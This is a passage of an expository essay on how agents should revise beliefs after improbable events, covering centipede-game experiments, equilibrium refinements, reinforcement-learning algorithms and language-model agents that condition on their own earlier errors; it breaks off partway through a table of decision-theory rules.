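Their example is a text message asking for money. Suppose the sender has a 20% chance of being in need. A family member would ask with probability 0.5 if in need and 0.05 if not. An acquaintance would ask with probability 0.01 if in need and 0.001 if not, which is the same ratio. A fully trusting recipient would therefore put the chance of need at 71% in both cases. If the recipient instead thinks there is a 2% chance that any message comes from a scammer, who always asks, the chance of need is 65% when the message appears to come from the family member and only 26% when it appears to come from the acquaintance. The acquaintance's request is so unlikely that a scam becomes the better explanation, so the recipient's belief stays near the original 20%.

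A rare signal moves the agent back towards its prior in this way whenever the alternative process is uninformative, as the scammer is. Noor and Yang contrast this with Ortoleva's agent, which reacts to a surprise by changing its prior. The same observation can lead one agent to abandon its prior and another to return to it. Either response can be sensible, depending on whether the agent has better reason to doubt its model or the source of the observation.

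Noor and Yang study rare signals, but their formula also covers a signal that the stated source could never send. The agent then attributes the signal entirely to the alternative process, and if that process is uninformative, the agent keeps its prior exactly. The robot would conclude that its camera had malfunctioned and that it was in the left-hand corridor after all. If it treated each new image as a separate possible malfunction, it would conclude the same from the next hundred. To learn from them, it would need to consider that something other than a random fault might produce the same image a hundred times.

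### Belief revision without probabilities

Philosophers and computer scientists have a parallel theory in which an agent accepts some statements and not others, without assigning them numbers. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published its standard axioms, the AGM postulates, in 1985. The agent must accept any new information it learns. If the information is compatible with everything it already believes, it adds the information and gives up nothing. Otherwise it must give up enough of its old beliefs to remain consistent. Further postulates relate what the agent believes after learning two things to what it believes after learning one of them, much as Rényi's third condition does.

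Logic does not determine which beliefs the agent should give up. Before seeing the image, the robot believes that its motor obeyed, its camera works and its map is right. After seeing it, the robot cannot keep all three beliefs. In Gärdenfors and Makinson's version of the theory, the agent ranks its beliefs by how firmly they are entrenched and gives up the least entrenched first. A robot that relies on its map more than on its motor will conclude that the motor slipped. If its beliefs about the motor and the camera are equally entrenched, it will conclude that one or the other failed, but it won't have the odds it may need to decide whether an inspection is worthwhile.

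Whether the robot can distrust the news while meeting the requirement to accept it depends on what the news is. If it learns "this is the right-hand corridor", it has to believe that, but if it learns "the camera reports the right-hand corridor", it can accept that the camera reported this and still think the camera is wrong. Describing observations as reports leaves more explanations open, and designers can usually do this with little difficulty.

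Two robots could both satisfy Rényi's conditions, dynamic coherence and the AGM postulates, yet explain the same image differently, one by a fault in its motor and the other by an error in its map. The axioms ensure that each robot has an answer and restrict how its answers to different surprises can fit together, but they do not rank the explanations. Watching the robots on ordinary patrols would not reveal their rankings either because, as Ortoleva points out, an agent's behaviour shows which alternative prior it holds only after an event that makes the agent use it.

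The designers have to find the ranking elsewhere, and sometimes they can do better by using recorded error rates instead. If maintenance records show that the motor slips once in 10,000 turns and that one junction in 500 has a mapping error, the robot's model should include those rates. Bayes' rule then works without repair, and it makes a map error 20 times as likely as a slip if either would produce the image. No such record exists for a forgotten exception in the program, so its place in the ranking remains a matter of judgement.

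## How do people respond to moves they thought would not be made?

Experimenters need a game in which surprises are common, because ordinary play doesn't reveal how an agent would explain a surprise. The centipede game is suitable because people keep making the move that backward induction rules out.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, had 138 undergraduates at Caltech and Pasadena City College play for cash. *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes the rules. Two pots of money start at 40 cents and 10 cents. On each turn, a player can either take the larger pot, which ends the game and leaves the other player the smaller one, or pass, which doubles both pots and gives the other player the turn. Each student was either Red, who moved first, or Blue, and played ten games,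 each against a different opponent.

By backward induction, Red takes the 40 cents at once. The table gives the payoffs in dollars and the results for the four-move game, taken from McKelvey and Palfrey's 2015 erratum to a later analysis of the same data.

| Move | Red gets if the mover takes | Blue gets if the mover takes | Games that got this far | Share of movers who took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
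| 1 (Red) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 281 | 7% |
| 2 (Blue) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 261 | 38% |
| 3 (Red) | 1.60 | 0.40 | 161 | 64% |
| 4 (Blue) | 0.80 | 3.20 | 57 | 75% |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 | 14 | |

In a six-move version, the Red player took at the first move in only 2 of 281 games. Larger stakes made some difference. EconPort, an economics teaching site, reports that 15% of first movers took at the first move in a high-payoff version. Of all the subjects, one took at every opportunity and nine never took.

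Passing was usually the better choice against these opponents. Before the last move, a player who passes gets half as much as by taking if the other player then takes, but can get four times as much if the other player also passes. Passing is therefore worthwhile if the other player has more than a 1 in 7 chance of passing. At move 4, Blue passed in 14 of 57 games, or about 1 in 4, so a Red who passed at move 3 could expect about $2.18 instead of $1.60. Passing was also better on average at moves 1 and 2. A Blue who saw Red pass and still relied on backward induction would have earned less on average than one who passed. But the take rates don't show what any particular Blue thought Red was doing.

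### Altruists, errors or both

McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 model explains passing in the centipede game in two ways. A few players are altruists who always pass. The rest are selfish but know that altruists exist, and they sometimes choose the wrong action or misjudge how common altruists are. *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games* (Kawagoe and Takizawa, 2010) reports that McKelvey and Palfrey put the share of altruists at about 5% and found both kinds of error statistically significant.

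The altruists' 5% share is less than 1 in 7, so they alone would not make passing worthwhile. They have a larger effect because selfish players imitate them, just as an ordinary Ann might pose as the always-across type. Even a Blue who suspects a trick may pass once, expecting to take a larger pot later.

In 1998, McKelvey and Palfrey tried to explain the same data with errors alone. Their *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) uses a model in which, as under Myerson's rule, costlier mistakes are rarer. As Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain, players in such an equilibrium also have correct beliefs about how often the others make each choice. In the version for two actions, the probability of taking is

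P(take) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × *d*)),

where *d* is the expected payoff from taking minus the expected payoff from passing. The number λ measures how sensitive players are to that difference. If λ is zero, they choose at random, and as λ grows, they come closer to always making the better choice.

For the four-move game, McKelvey and Palfrey estimated λ at 1.70. The predictions follow from the last move backwards:

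1. At move 4, Blue loses $1.60 by passing, so it takes with probability 0.94.
2. At move 3, Red expects 0.94 × 0.80 + 0.06 × 6.40, or about $1.15, from passing and $1.60 from taking. The difference is smaller, so Red takes with probability 0.68.
3. At move 2, Blue expects about $1.26 from passing and only $0.80 from taking, so it takes with probability 0.32.

As in Rosenthal's example, a small chance of a mistake at the end makes it better to pass near the start. The erratum also includes estimates for a model in which some players are altruists. The next table compares both models with the observed take rates.

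| Move | Four moves: observed | Errors only | Errors and altruists | Six moves: observed | Errors only | Errors and altruists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 25% | 9% | 1% | 24% | 3% |
| 2 | 38% | 32% | 31% | 6% | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 64% | 68% | 78% | 21% | 24% | 9% |
| 4 | 75% | 94% | 94% | 53% | 48% | 54% |
| 5 | | | | 73% | 84% | 87% |
| 6 | | | | 85% | 98% | 93% |

A model with only errors reproduces the rise in taking but predicts far too much taking at the first move. Adding altruists largely corrects this and improves the log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit, by 22 points in the four-move game and 80 in the six-move game. An improvement of about 2 points would normally justify one extra parameter. These figures overstate the evidence somewhat because each person appears in ten games, but the improvement is large. At move 3, though, the model with altruists fits worse than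 the model with only errors in both games.

The estimates of λ are another reason for caution. In the model with altruists, λ is 3.31 for the four-move game and 1.33 for the six-move game. If λ measured only how carefully students choose, it should not fall by more than half when the experimenters add two moves. It may also reflect other differences between the games, such as the larger sums at the end of the six-move game.

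The model with altruists also implies that players should learn very little from a pass. For the four-move game, it puts the share of altruists at 4%. A selfish Red passes at move 1 with probability 0.91, so after seeing a pass Blue should raise its probability that Red is an altruist only to

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.91) = 0.044.

A selfish Blue passes less often at move 2, so a pass there is better evidence of altruism, but it raises Red's probability that Blue is an altruist only from 4% to about 6%. In this account, players expect the pass that backward induction rules out. Most of them don't need to revise their model of the opponent, because it already allows for selfish people who pass.

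### Selfish players with a wrong model

Kawagoe and Takizawa offer a third explanation, in which players are selfish and choose deliberately but reason only a few steps ahead. In a common version, called level-k, a level-0 player moves at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on.

A level-1 Red in the four-move game thinks Blue is equally likely to take or pass at move 4. Passing at move 3 is worth $3.60 on average, so this Red never takes. A level-2 Red expects a level-1 Blue to take at move 4, so it passes at move 1 and takes at move 3. A level-3 Blue expects this and takes at move 2. Only a level-4 Red, which expects Blue to take at move 2, takes the 40 cents at move 1.

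Kawagoe and Takizawa compared the models using only first-round data, before players had learned from earlier games. In the first round of the 1992 experiment, nobody took at the first move, and four-move games most often ended at move 3 and six-move games at move 5. Across several centipede experiments, they found that level-k consistently predicted first-round play better than the error model, even with altruists included.

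Level-k players can observe moves to which they assigned exactly zero probability. A level-5 Blue is certain that Red will take at move 1, so a pass refutes its model. Blue might decide that Red made a mistake, or that Red reasons fewer steps ahead than Blue had thought. The fitted levels describe how people start to play, so they don't determine which explanation Blue would choose.

### Games that give altruists no reason to pass

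Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey tried to separate altruism from error by keeping the total payoff fixed. In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (1996), the two players always share $3.20. The pots start equal, and each pass moves a quarter of one pot into the other. An altruist who cares about the total gains nothing by passing, and one who cares about fairness should take immediately.

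More than half of the games still went past the first move. Passing was also riskier than before. A Red who passes at move 1 gets $1.20 instead of $1.60 if Blue takes, and can get $2.30 if Blue passes, so passing is worthwhile only if Blue passes more than 36% of the time. Kawagoe and Takizawa report that in the first round of the six-move version, 28% of games ended at move 1 and 55% at move 2. About a quarter of the Blues who had a turn passed, so the Reds who passed at move 1 would have earned more on average by taking. In the ten-move version, almost three-quarters of the Blues passed, which made passing at move 1 more profitable for Red than taking.

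Palfrey concluded at the time that "you don't have to hypothesize altruists" to explain the results. But the constant-sum games show only that people pass even when altruism gives them no reason to, so some of the passing in the original experiment probably had other causes too. They don't rule out altruism when passing made both players richer, and the later estimates suggest it was present.

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt found a similar sensitivity to payoffs in ten kinds of game that subjects played only once. People behaved much as equilibrium theory predicts in one version of each game, but not in another version with different payoffs. Goeree and Holt argue that the theory's failures generally make sense if people reason imprecisely about what others will do and stand to lose more from some errors than from others. An observer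 who wants to know whether a deviation was a mistake should therefore first work out how much the player lost by deviating.

### Chess players

If students pass because they cannot follow the backward-induction argument, people who are used to looking several moves ahead should pass less. Palacios-Huerta and Volij tested this with highly ranked chess players in *Field centipedes* (2009). According to *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a set of course notes from Causal Methods, stopping at once gave the first player $4 and the second $1, while six passes gave them $256 and $64. Of the chess players, 69% stopped at the first move, including all of the Grandmasters.

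Palacios-Huerta and Volij then matched students with chess players in a laboratory. The students played closer to equilibrium when they faced chess players. This result is more informative than the Grandmasters' perfect record because facing a chess player can change what a student expects the other player to do, but it doesn't make the student better at backward induction. A student who thinks a chess player has less than a 1 in 7 chance of passing in reply should take, but the same student can sensibly pass against a classmate.

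*Checkmate* tests chess players in the centipede game and in games of pure backward induction, such as a race to 100, in which players take turns adding to a running total. Many of them solved the backward induction games, but their performance was not systematically related to their choices in the centipede game. Stopping at once in the centipede game is therefore a poor measure of reasoning ability. A strong reasoner who expects the other player to pass has a good reason to pass too.

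Neither result shows how a Grandmaster would explain an opponent's unexpected pass. When every Grandmaster who moves first ends the game, their opponents have no pass to explain.

### Reading a motive into an unexpected message

Researchers can test whether people use forward induction with signalling games, in which the sender of a message has private information. Under the intuitive criterion, a common refinement for these games, the receiver of an unexpected message rules out any sender who could not possibly gain by sending it.

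In a 1998 article, McKelvey and Palfrey reexamined signalling experiments by Banks and colleagues and by Brandts and Holt. Their error model selects one equilibrium in almost every game as errors become ever rarer. That equilibrium predicted the observed patterns of behaviour even where it conflicted with the intuitive criterion.

These experiments are evidence against assuming that people will find the clever motive behind a surprising message. They are weaker evidence that receivers regard such messages as mistakes, because the experiments recorded only which response each receiver chose. A receiver could choose the same response because they think the sender made a mistake or because they haven't thought about the sender's motives.

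### Asking players what they believe

Actions alone leave this ambiguity, so Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, paid players to state their beliefs. The subjects were 120 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each played 15 rounds in a fixed role, A or B, with a new random match after every round. Half of them played this three-move game, with payoffs in points worth 40 cents each:

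| Game ends | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A goes out at move 1 | 20 | 10 |
| B goes out at move 2 | 10 | 40 |
| A goes out at move 3 | 40 | 30 |
| A stays in at move 3 | 25 | 45 |

The other half played a version in which the two payoffs always added up to 50. Wang chose the split so that the same beliefs would justify the same moves in both versions. A should stay in at move 1 if it thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that B will stay in, and B should stay in at move 2 if it thinks there is more than a 2/3 chance that A will stay in again.

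Players first chose a complete plan. A then predicted whether B had chosen to stay in. B filled in a table of six probabilities, covering every combination of A's possible plans and predictions. If A stayed in at move 1, B learned this and filled in the table again. The second table directly measures what B believes after A has left the backward-induction path.

If A cares only about money and chooses well, it stays in at move 1 only if it expects B to stay in and plans to go out at move 3. If B still believes A is rational, B should therefore put 100% on that combination in the second table. Wang found that in both versions, B did this far less than 100% of the time. Many second movers did not keep the belief in A's rationality that forward induction requires.

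At the start, Bs in the constant-sum game were more inclined than Bs in the game with growing payoffs to believe that A was rational and would go out at once, and this belief became more common with experience. But after A stayed in, they were less likely than Bs in the other game to regard A as rational. One possible reason is that staying in could make both players better off only when the total grew, so it was harder to think of a good motive for it in the constant-sum game.

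The evidence for this last difference is weak (*p* = 0.09), and Wang calls the difference significant in one part of the paper and not significant in another. The standard for belief is also strict, because a B who was 95% confident that A was rational counts as not believing it.

Wang's explanation is that some players value a larger total as well as their own payoff. When the total could grow, A more often planned to stay in and then go out, as this explanation predicts (*p* = 0.06). If Wang is right, B is wrong to assume that A cares only about its own money, and A's staying in is evidence of a fault in B's model rather than of a tremble.

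Some players in role B had thought A might stay in. Suppose B initially gave 60% to A going out at once, 30% to A staying in and then going out, and 10% to A staying in twice. Once A has stayed in, Bayes' rule requires B to raise the last two to 75% and 25%. Only a B who had given zero probability to every combination in which A stayed in had no rule to determine the second table, like the patrol robot.

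The design also separates belief from action more completely than most real situations do. B had committed to a plan before filling in either table, so it could not act on what it learned from A's move. If B decided that A was irrational, it might have wanted to change its plan or still judged the same move best.

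## Should an agent that has made an error expect to make more?

Wang's subjects had to explain someone else's move, but a player's own slip can also take it to a point it meant to avoid. Suppose the patrol robot confirms from its motor log that the motor slipped at the first junction. That explains why it is in the right-hand corridor, but the robot still has to decide how far to trust its motor at the next junction, where a wrong turn leads to the stairs.

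The robot should allow for its own later errors under Selten's definition, which game theorists call extensive-form perfect equilibrium when they apply it move by move. Under van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (1984), it should allow only for errors by other players. *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) explains that a player's own mistakes then matter only because they can take it to a point it would not otherwise have reached. Once there, the player still assumes that it will make no more mistakes.

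Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, illustrate the difference with a single player who can take a payoff of 1 immediately or continue to a second choice between 1 and 0. If the player might slip at the second choice, continuing is worth slightly less than 1, so under Selten's definition the player should take the payoff immediately. Under van Damme's, the two plans are equally good. Blume and Meier find it odd that the plans tie, because a player who knows that mistakes are possible has no reason to run the risk.

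### A vote on who should decide

The voting game in *Two examples of strategic equilibrium* (Mertens, 1995) supports the opposite view. Two players agree on what the right decision is, but have to vote on which of them will make it. If both vote for the same player, that player decides. If each votes for itself, a coin toss picks one of them. If each votes for the other, the right decision follows automatically. In Hillas and Kohlberg's version, the right decision gives both players 10. A wrong decision gives 0 to the player who made it and 1 to the other.

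Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the probabilities that player 1 and player 2 would decide wrongly by mistake. Player 1's expected payoffs are:

| | Player 2 votes for player 1 | Player 2 votes for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 votes for itself | 10 − 10*e*₁ | 10 − 5*e*₁ − 4.5*e*₂ |
| Player 1 votes for player 2 | 10 | 10 − 9*e*₂ |

If player 1 assumes it will make no mistake, *e*₁ is zero. Voting for itself is then never worse than voting for player 2, and is better if player 2 votes for itself and might err. Player 2 can reason the same way, so in the quasi-perfect equilibrium both vote for themselves and would decide correctly.

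If player 1 allows for its own mistakes, voting for player 2 gains 10*e*₁ in the left column and 5*e*₁ − 4.5*e*₂ in the right column. Both gains are positive whenever player 1 is at least as likely to err as player 2. One of the players is always at least as likely to err as the other, so in every extensive-form perfect equilibrium at least one of them votes for the other.

Mertens concludes that quasi-perfect equilibrium may be the better concept, since Selten's definition rules out the plan that is best for each player whatever the other does. But that plan includes making the right decision, which a player with a real error rate cannot guarantee. If player 1 errs 2% of the time and player 2 errs 1% of the time, and player 2 votes for itself, player 1 gets about 9.86 by voting for itself and 9.91 by voting for player 2, so it is sensible for player 1, who errs more often, to defer.

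Hillas and Kohlberg trace the disagreement to what trembles represent. If trembles are real mistakes, a player has to account for its own. If they represent doubt about what other players intend, the player can leave out its own trembles, because it knows its own intentions. The robot's motor slips regardless of what the robot intends, so Selten's approach suits the robot better.

Blume and Meier propose a compromise in which players allow for their own later slips but treat them as infinitely less likely than other players' slips. Their single player then takes the payoff at once, and Mertens' voters still vote for themselves. The drawback is that two players must disagree about how likely the same slip is. Blume and Meier suggest that the members of an ethnic group or an organisation might likewise trust each other more than they trust outsiders.

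### Errors that do not vanish

For almost all payoffs, extensive-form perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium give the same policies. Both definitions let error probabilities shrink to zero, so a player's own errors affect its choice only when its plans would otherwise tie. Real error rates stay above zero and can affect the choice even when there is no tie.

Suppose a safe route pays 9. A risky route pays 10, but it takes five correct moves in a row, and a single error ends it at −100. If the agent errs with probability *e* on each move, the risky route is worth

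10 × (1 − *e*)⁵ − 100 × (1 − (1 − *e*)⁵) = 110 × (1 − *e*)⁵ − 100.

As *e* goes to zero, this approaches 10, so the risky route is better under both definitions. At an error rate of 0.01, the risky route is worth only about 4.6, and the agent should take the safe route. The two routes are equally good at an error rate of about 0.0018, or one error in roughly 550 moves.

Two standard algorithms in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, disagree about this choice. Q-learning and SARSA both keep a table with an estimated value *Q* for every action in every situation. After each move, they adjust the estimate towards the reward just received plus the value of what comes next. If later rewards count in full, the targets are:

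- Q-learning: reward + the highest *Q* among the actions available next
- SARSA: reward + the *Q* of the action the agent actually takes next

During training, the agent sometimes takes an action other than the one it rates highest, in order to explore. Suppose it makes the wrong move 1% of the time for this reason. Q-learning leaves these errors out of its estimates, because it always assumes that the best action comes next. SARSA includes them. Here is what each position on the risky route is worth under the two algorithms:

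| Correct moves still needed | Q-learning | SARSA |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 8.9 |

The Q-learning agent therefore prefers the risky route and the SARSA agent the safe one. While exploration continues, the Q-learning agent averages 4.6 on the risky route, although its estimate for that route is 10. If its designers turn exploration off after training and it makes no other errors, it gets the full 10, and the SARSA agent has been too cautious. If the errors come from a slipping motor, they will continue after training, and SARSA's estimate is correct.

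### When something changes the chosen action

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies the general problem. It starts from the Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, which specifies the possible states and actions, the rewards, and the probability of each next state. It adds a rule that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the state and the agent's policy. The rule can represent a damaged motor, exploration, or a constraint someone has imposed on the agent.

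SARSA now has two possible versions, because the action the agent chooses next may differ from the one it carries out. "Virtual Sarsa" updates with the chosen action and "Empirical Sarsa" with the executed one. For each algorithm, the table shows what the policy it is meant to learn takes into account.

| Algorithm | Changes to later actions | Changes to the current action |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | no |
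| Virtual Sarsa | no | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Direct maximisation of total reward | yes | yes |

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nothing ever changed the agent's actions. The proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and Virtual Sarsa must also gradually stop exploring. Empirical Sarsa converges under similar conditions if its equations have a solution, but they don't always have one. Direct maximisation includes evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and keep those that get more reward.

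The last move of the risky route shows Empirical Sarsa's mixed result most clearly. Suppose the agent can stop there for a certain 9.5 or attempt the last move, which is worth 8.9 after allowing for a 1% chance of error. Empirical Sarsa records the correct move and the error as different actions, worth 10 and −100, so it compares 10 with 9.5 and attempts the move. One step earlier, it correctly values reaching this position at 8.9.

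Langlois and Everitt also tested the algorithms in a small grid world where the agent can drink whisky on its way to a goal. The whisky gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random. After 100 million training steps, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa typically drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy avoided it.

The designers can change this result by logging the action the agent chose. A drunken stumble then counts as part of the environment's response, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. Whether the algorithm plans for a slip can therefore depend on whether the designers count it as the agent's error or as part of the environment.

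### Learning an error rate from one error

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows how often it errs. If it doesn't, each error is also evidence about the rate. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a rate with a Beta distribution. An agent with a Beta(1, 99) prior behaves as if it had already seen 1 error in 100 moves, so it estimates its error rate at 0.010. If its next move is an error, the count becomes 2 in 101, and the estimate rises to about 0.020. With a Beta(10, 990) prior, the count goes from 10 in 1,000 to 11 in 1,001, and the estimate rises only to about 0.011.

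This difference can change the agent's decision. Suppose the safe route yields 2 instead of 9. Both agents first take the risky route, which they value at between 4.6 and 4.7. After one error, the agent with the Beta(1, 99) prior values the risky route at −0.3 and switches to the safe one. The other agent values the risky route at 4.1 and keeps taking it. The first agent would need 99 correct moves in a row to bring its estimated error rate back to 0.010.

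Suppose instead that the robot's prior gives a 4.5% chance that its motor is worn and slips on one turn in five, and a 95.5% chance that the motor is sound and slips on one turn in 1,000. The overall chance of a slip is again about 1%, but a single slip makes it 90% likely that the motor is worn.

| Prior belief | Chance of an error before | Chance of another after one error |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 990) | 1.0% | 1.1% |
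| Beta(1, 99) | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Motor probably sound, possibly worn | 1.0% | 18% |

Selten's independent trembles correspond to an error rate that the agent already knows exactly. The Beta(10, 990) agent comes close to knowing its rate this well. The robot that suspects a worn motor has found a probable model fault, because it had been treating the motor as sound. Beta(1, 99) lies between these two cases, and there is no set amount of revision at which a tremble becomes a model fault. The agent needs only the numbers in the last column to choose a route.

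### Agents that predict their own actions

A language model predicts how a text will continue. Developers can turn it into an agent by giving it a record of a task, including its own earlier actions and their results, and carrying out the action it predicts next. The same prediction then serves as both the agent's self-model and its policy, so what it infers about itself from the record can directly affect what it does.

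One danger is that it will treat its own action as evidence of knowledge it doesn't have. Pedro Ortega and colleagues called this an auto-suggestive delusion in 2021. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, explain it with an expert trader who has private information about whether a stock will rise or fall. The expert buys before every rise, sells before every fall, and always makes a profit. A model trained on records of these trades never sees the private information. It correctly learns that a purchase by the expert is always followed by a profit:

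P(profit | the expert buys) = 1.

When the model trades for itself, it has to guess whether to buy or sell. If rises and falls are equally common,

P(profit | the model buys) = 1/2.

But the model uses only the fact that the record now contains a purchase, so it predicts a profit with certainty. Similarly, a model that guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a paper may treat its own sentence as evidence and repeat the claim with more confidence.

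Douglas and colleagues also describe a problem with predictions about later moves. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. These players win half the time after starting with a heart but only a quarter of the time after starting with a diamond, because most of them choose a heart in a later round. Two-thirds of the winning games therefore start with a heart.

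When asked to produce a winning game, the model starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. This is a mistake, because if it started with a diamond, it would choose diamonds in the remaining rounds and be sure to win. It plays as if a less competent player were going to take over. Van Damme's player assumes that it will make no later errors, whereas this model allows for errors that it would not make.

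Retraining the model on its own actions fixes both problems. In the card game, the model always wins after a diamond and wins half the time after a heart, so each round of retraining on its winning games doubles the odds of starting with a diamond. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to optimal policies in the limit. In the trading example, the retraining data would include the model's own purchases, which lose money half the time, so the model would stop treating them as signs of private information.

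### Earlier errors in the record

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a record of errors makes further errors more likely. Language models were given a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and the dictionary supplied all the information the models needed.

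All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would take 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to a total that was already wrong.

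To test whether the growing length of the record was causing the errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The largest models were still almost perfect when the history contained no errors. Accuracy fell as the proportion of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because training rewards models for continuing a text in the most likely way, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

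Self-conditioning differs from learning one's error rate. A self-conditioning model makes more errors after a mistake because its action is its prediction of what a player with that record would do next. The agent with the Beta(1, 99) prior instead learns to expect more errors, so it can choose a safer route.

Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to aim for success rather than for a likely continuation, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns made each turn more independent. For the other models, deleting the earlier history reduced the effect, and asking them to check their answers did not fully remove it.

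In real tasks, errors also cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 runs by agents from several developers, using step-by-step labels for the software and computer-use runs:

| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

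These increases resemble the worn motor more than either Beta prior, but they don't show that reading about an error caused the next one. Some tasks are harder than others, and a wrong step may delete a file or break a setting, which can cause further errors. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake, so they couldn't use it to estimate their error rate.

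An agent that notices an error may still repeat the action that just failed. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as repeating an earlier action and getting the same observation. Across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. Training one model on examples of its own loops reduced its looping from 57.3% to 6.1%. Clearing the record is a cruder remedy, and *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) points out that it also removes the diagnosis of what went wrong. Its method instead stops small models from repeating the exact call that just failed.

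Correcting the record can also do harm if the error has changed something outside it, which was not the case in the running-total task. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning grid. The researchers then edited the record but not the grid, let another model continue, and measured the share of the next few entries that were correct when the run ended.

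| Edit to the record | Entries right |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Neutral note added | 51% |
| Note added that identifies the error and gives the correct value | 66% |
| Error rewritten as a correct, completed action | 44% |

The last two edits both gave the model the correct value, but the rewritten record implied that the entry needed no further work. The note also came from the user, while the rewritten action appeared to be the agent's own. The models were continuing another model's work, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to their own errors.

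In a further test, Pakhomov and colleagues found that a note giving only the correct value raised the score by 11.7 points, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A note that identified the wrong entry without giving a replacement had no clear effect.

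## What if the model rules out an action the agent is still considering?

The patrol robot encountered a zero probability after it had turned right. An agent that predicts its own actions can encounter one earlier, while it is still deciding. If it is certain it will turn left, its model assigns probability zero to turning right. But to check that left is the better choice, it has to work out what would happen if it turned right.

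### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money, so it should obviously take the $10. But suppose it is certain that it will take the $5. Suppose also that it evaluates an action by conditioning on it, which means adding "I take this action" to what it knows and working out what payoff to expect. It then needs

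P(gets $10 | takes the $10 bill) = P(gets $10 and takes the $10 bill) / P(takes the $10 bill) = 0/0.

Bayes' rule allows the agent to expect any payoff from the $10 bill. If it expects less than $5, it takes the $5 bill, as it predicted, and never finds out what the other bill pays.

An agent with a separate list of what each action pays avoids this, because it can look up the value of taking the $10 bill without considering how likely it is to take it. The problem arises for agents that treat their own actions like any other observation. This approach, which philosophers call evidential decision theory, recommends the action that would be the best news for the agent to learn it had taken.

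Experience does not always correct the mistake. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent whose beliefs come from a logical inductor, an algorithm that sets probabilities for mathematical statements the way a betting market sets prices. Suppose one trader in this market starts with most of the money and bets that taking the $10 bill would pay less than taking the $5 bill. The agent believes the market and takes the $5. Because the agent did not take the $10, the market cancels the bets about it, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round.

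The agent can even prove that it should take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and searches for proofs about payoffs. It takes the $5 if it can prove that the $5 bill pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let S be the statement "If I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0."

1. If the agent proved S, it would take the $5.
2. The first half of S would then be true, because the $5 bill pays 5.
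3. The second half would be true as well, because in standard logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false.
4. So if S is provable, S is true.

Löb's theorem (1955) applies here. If a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds a proof of S, which Demski and Garrabrant call a spurious proof, and takes the $5.

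People also make absurd forecasts about actions they won't take. Someone about to take the $10 bill might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5." That forecast does no harm because it is about the worse bill, whereas the formal agent is stuck because its absurd forecast is about the better one.

### Remedies that resemble trembles

Selten dealt with 0/0 by making every move possible. Abram Demski, in *Troll Bridge*, lists four rules that do something similar for an agent's own actions:

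| Rule | The agent takes an action if |
|---|---|
| Chicken rule for proofs | it has proved that it won't take it |
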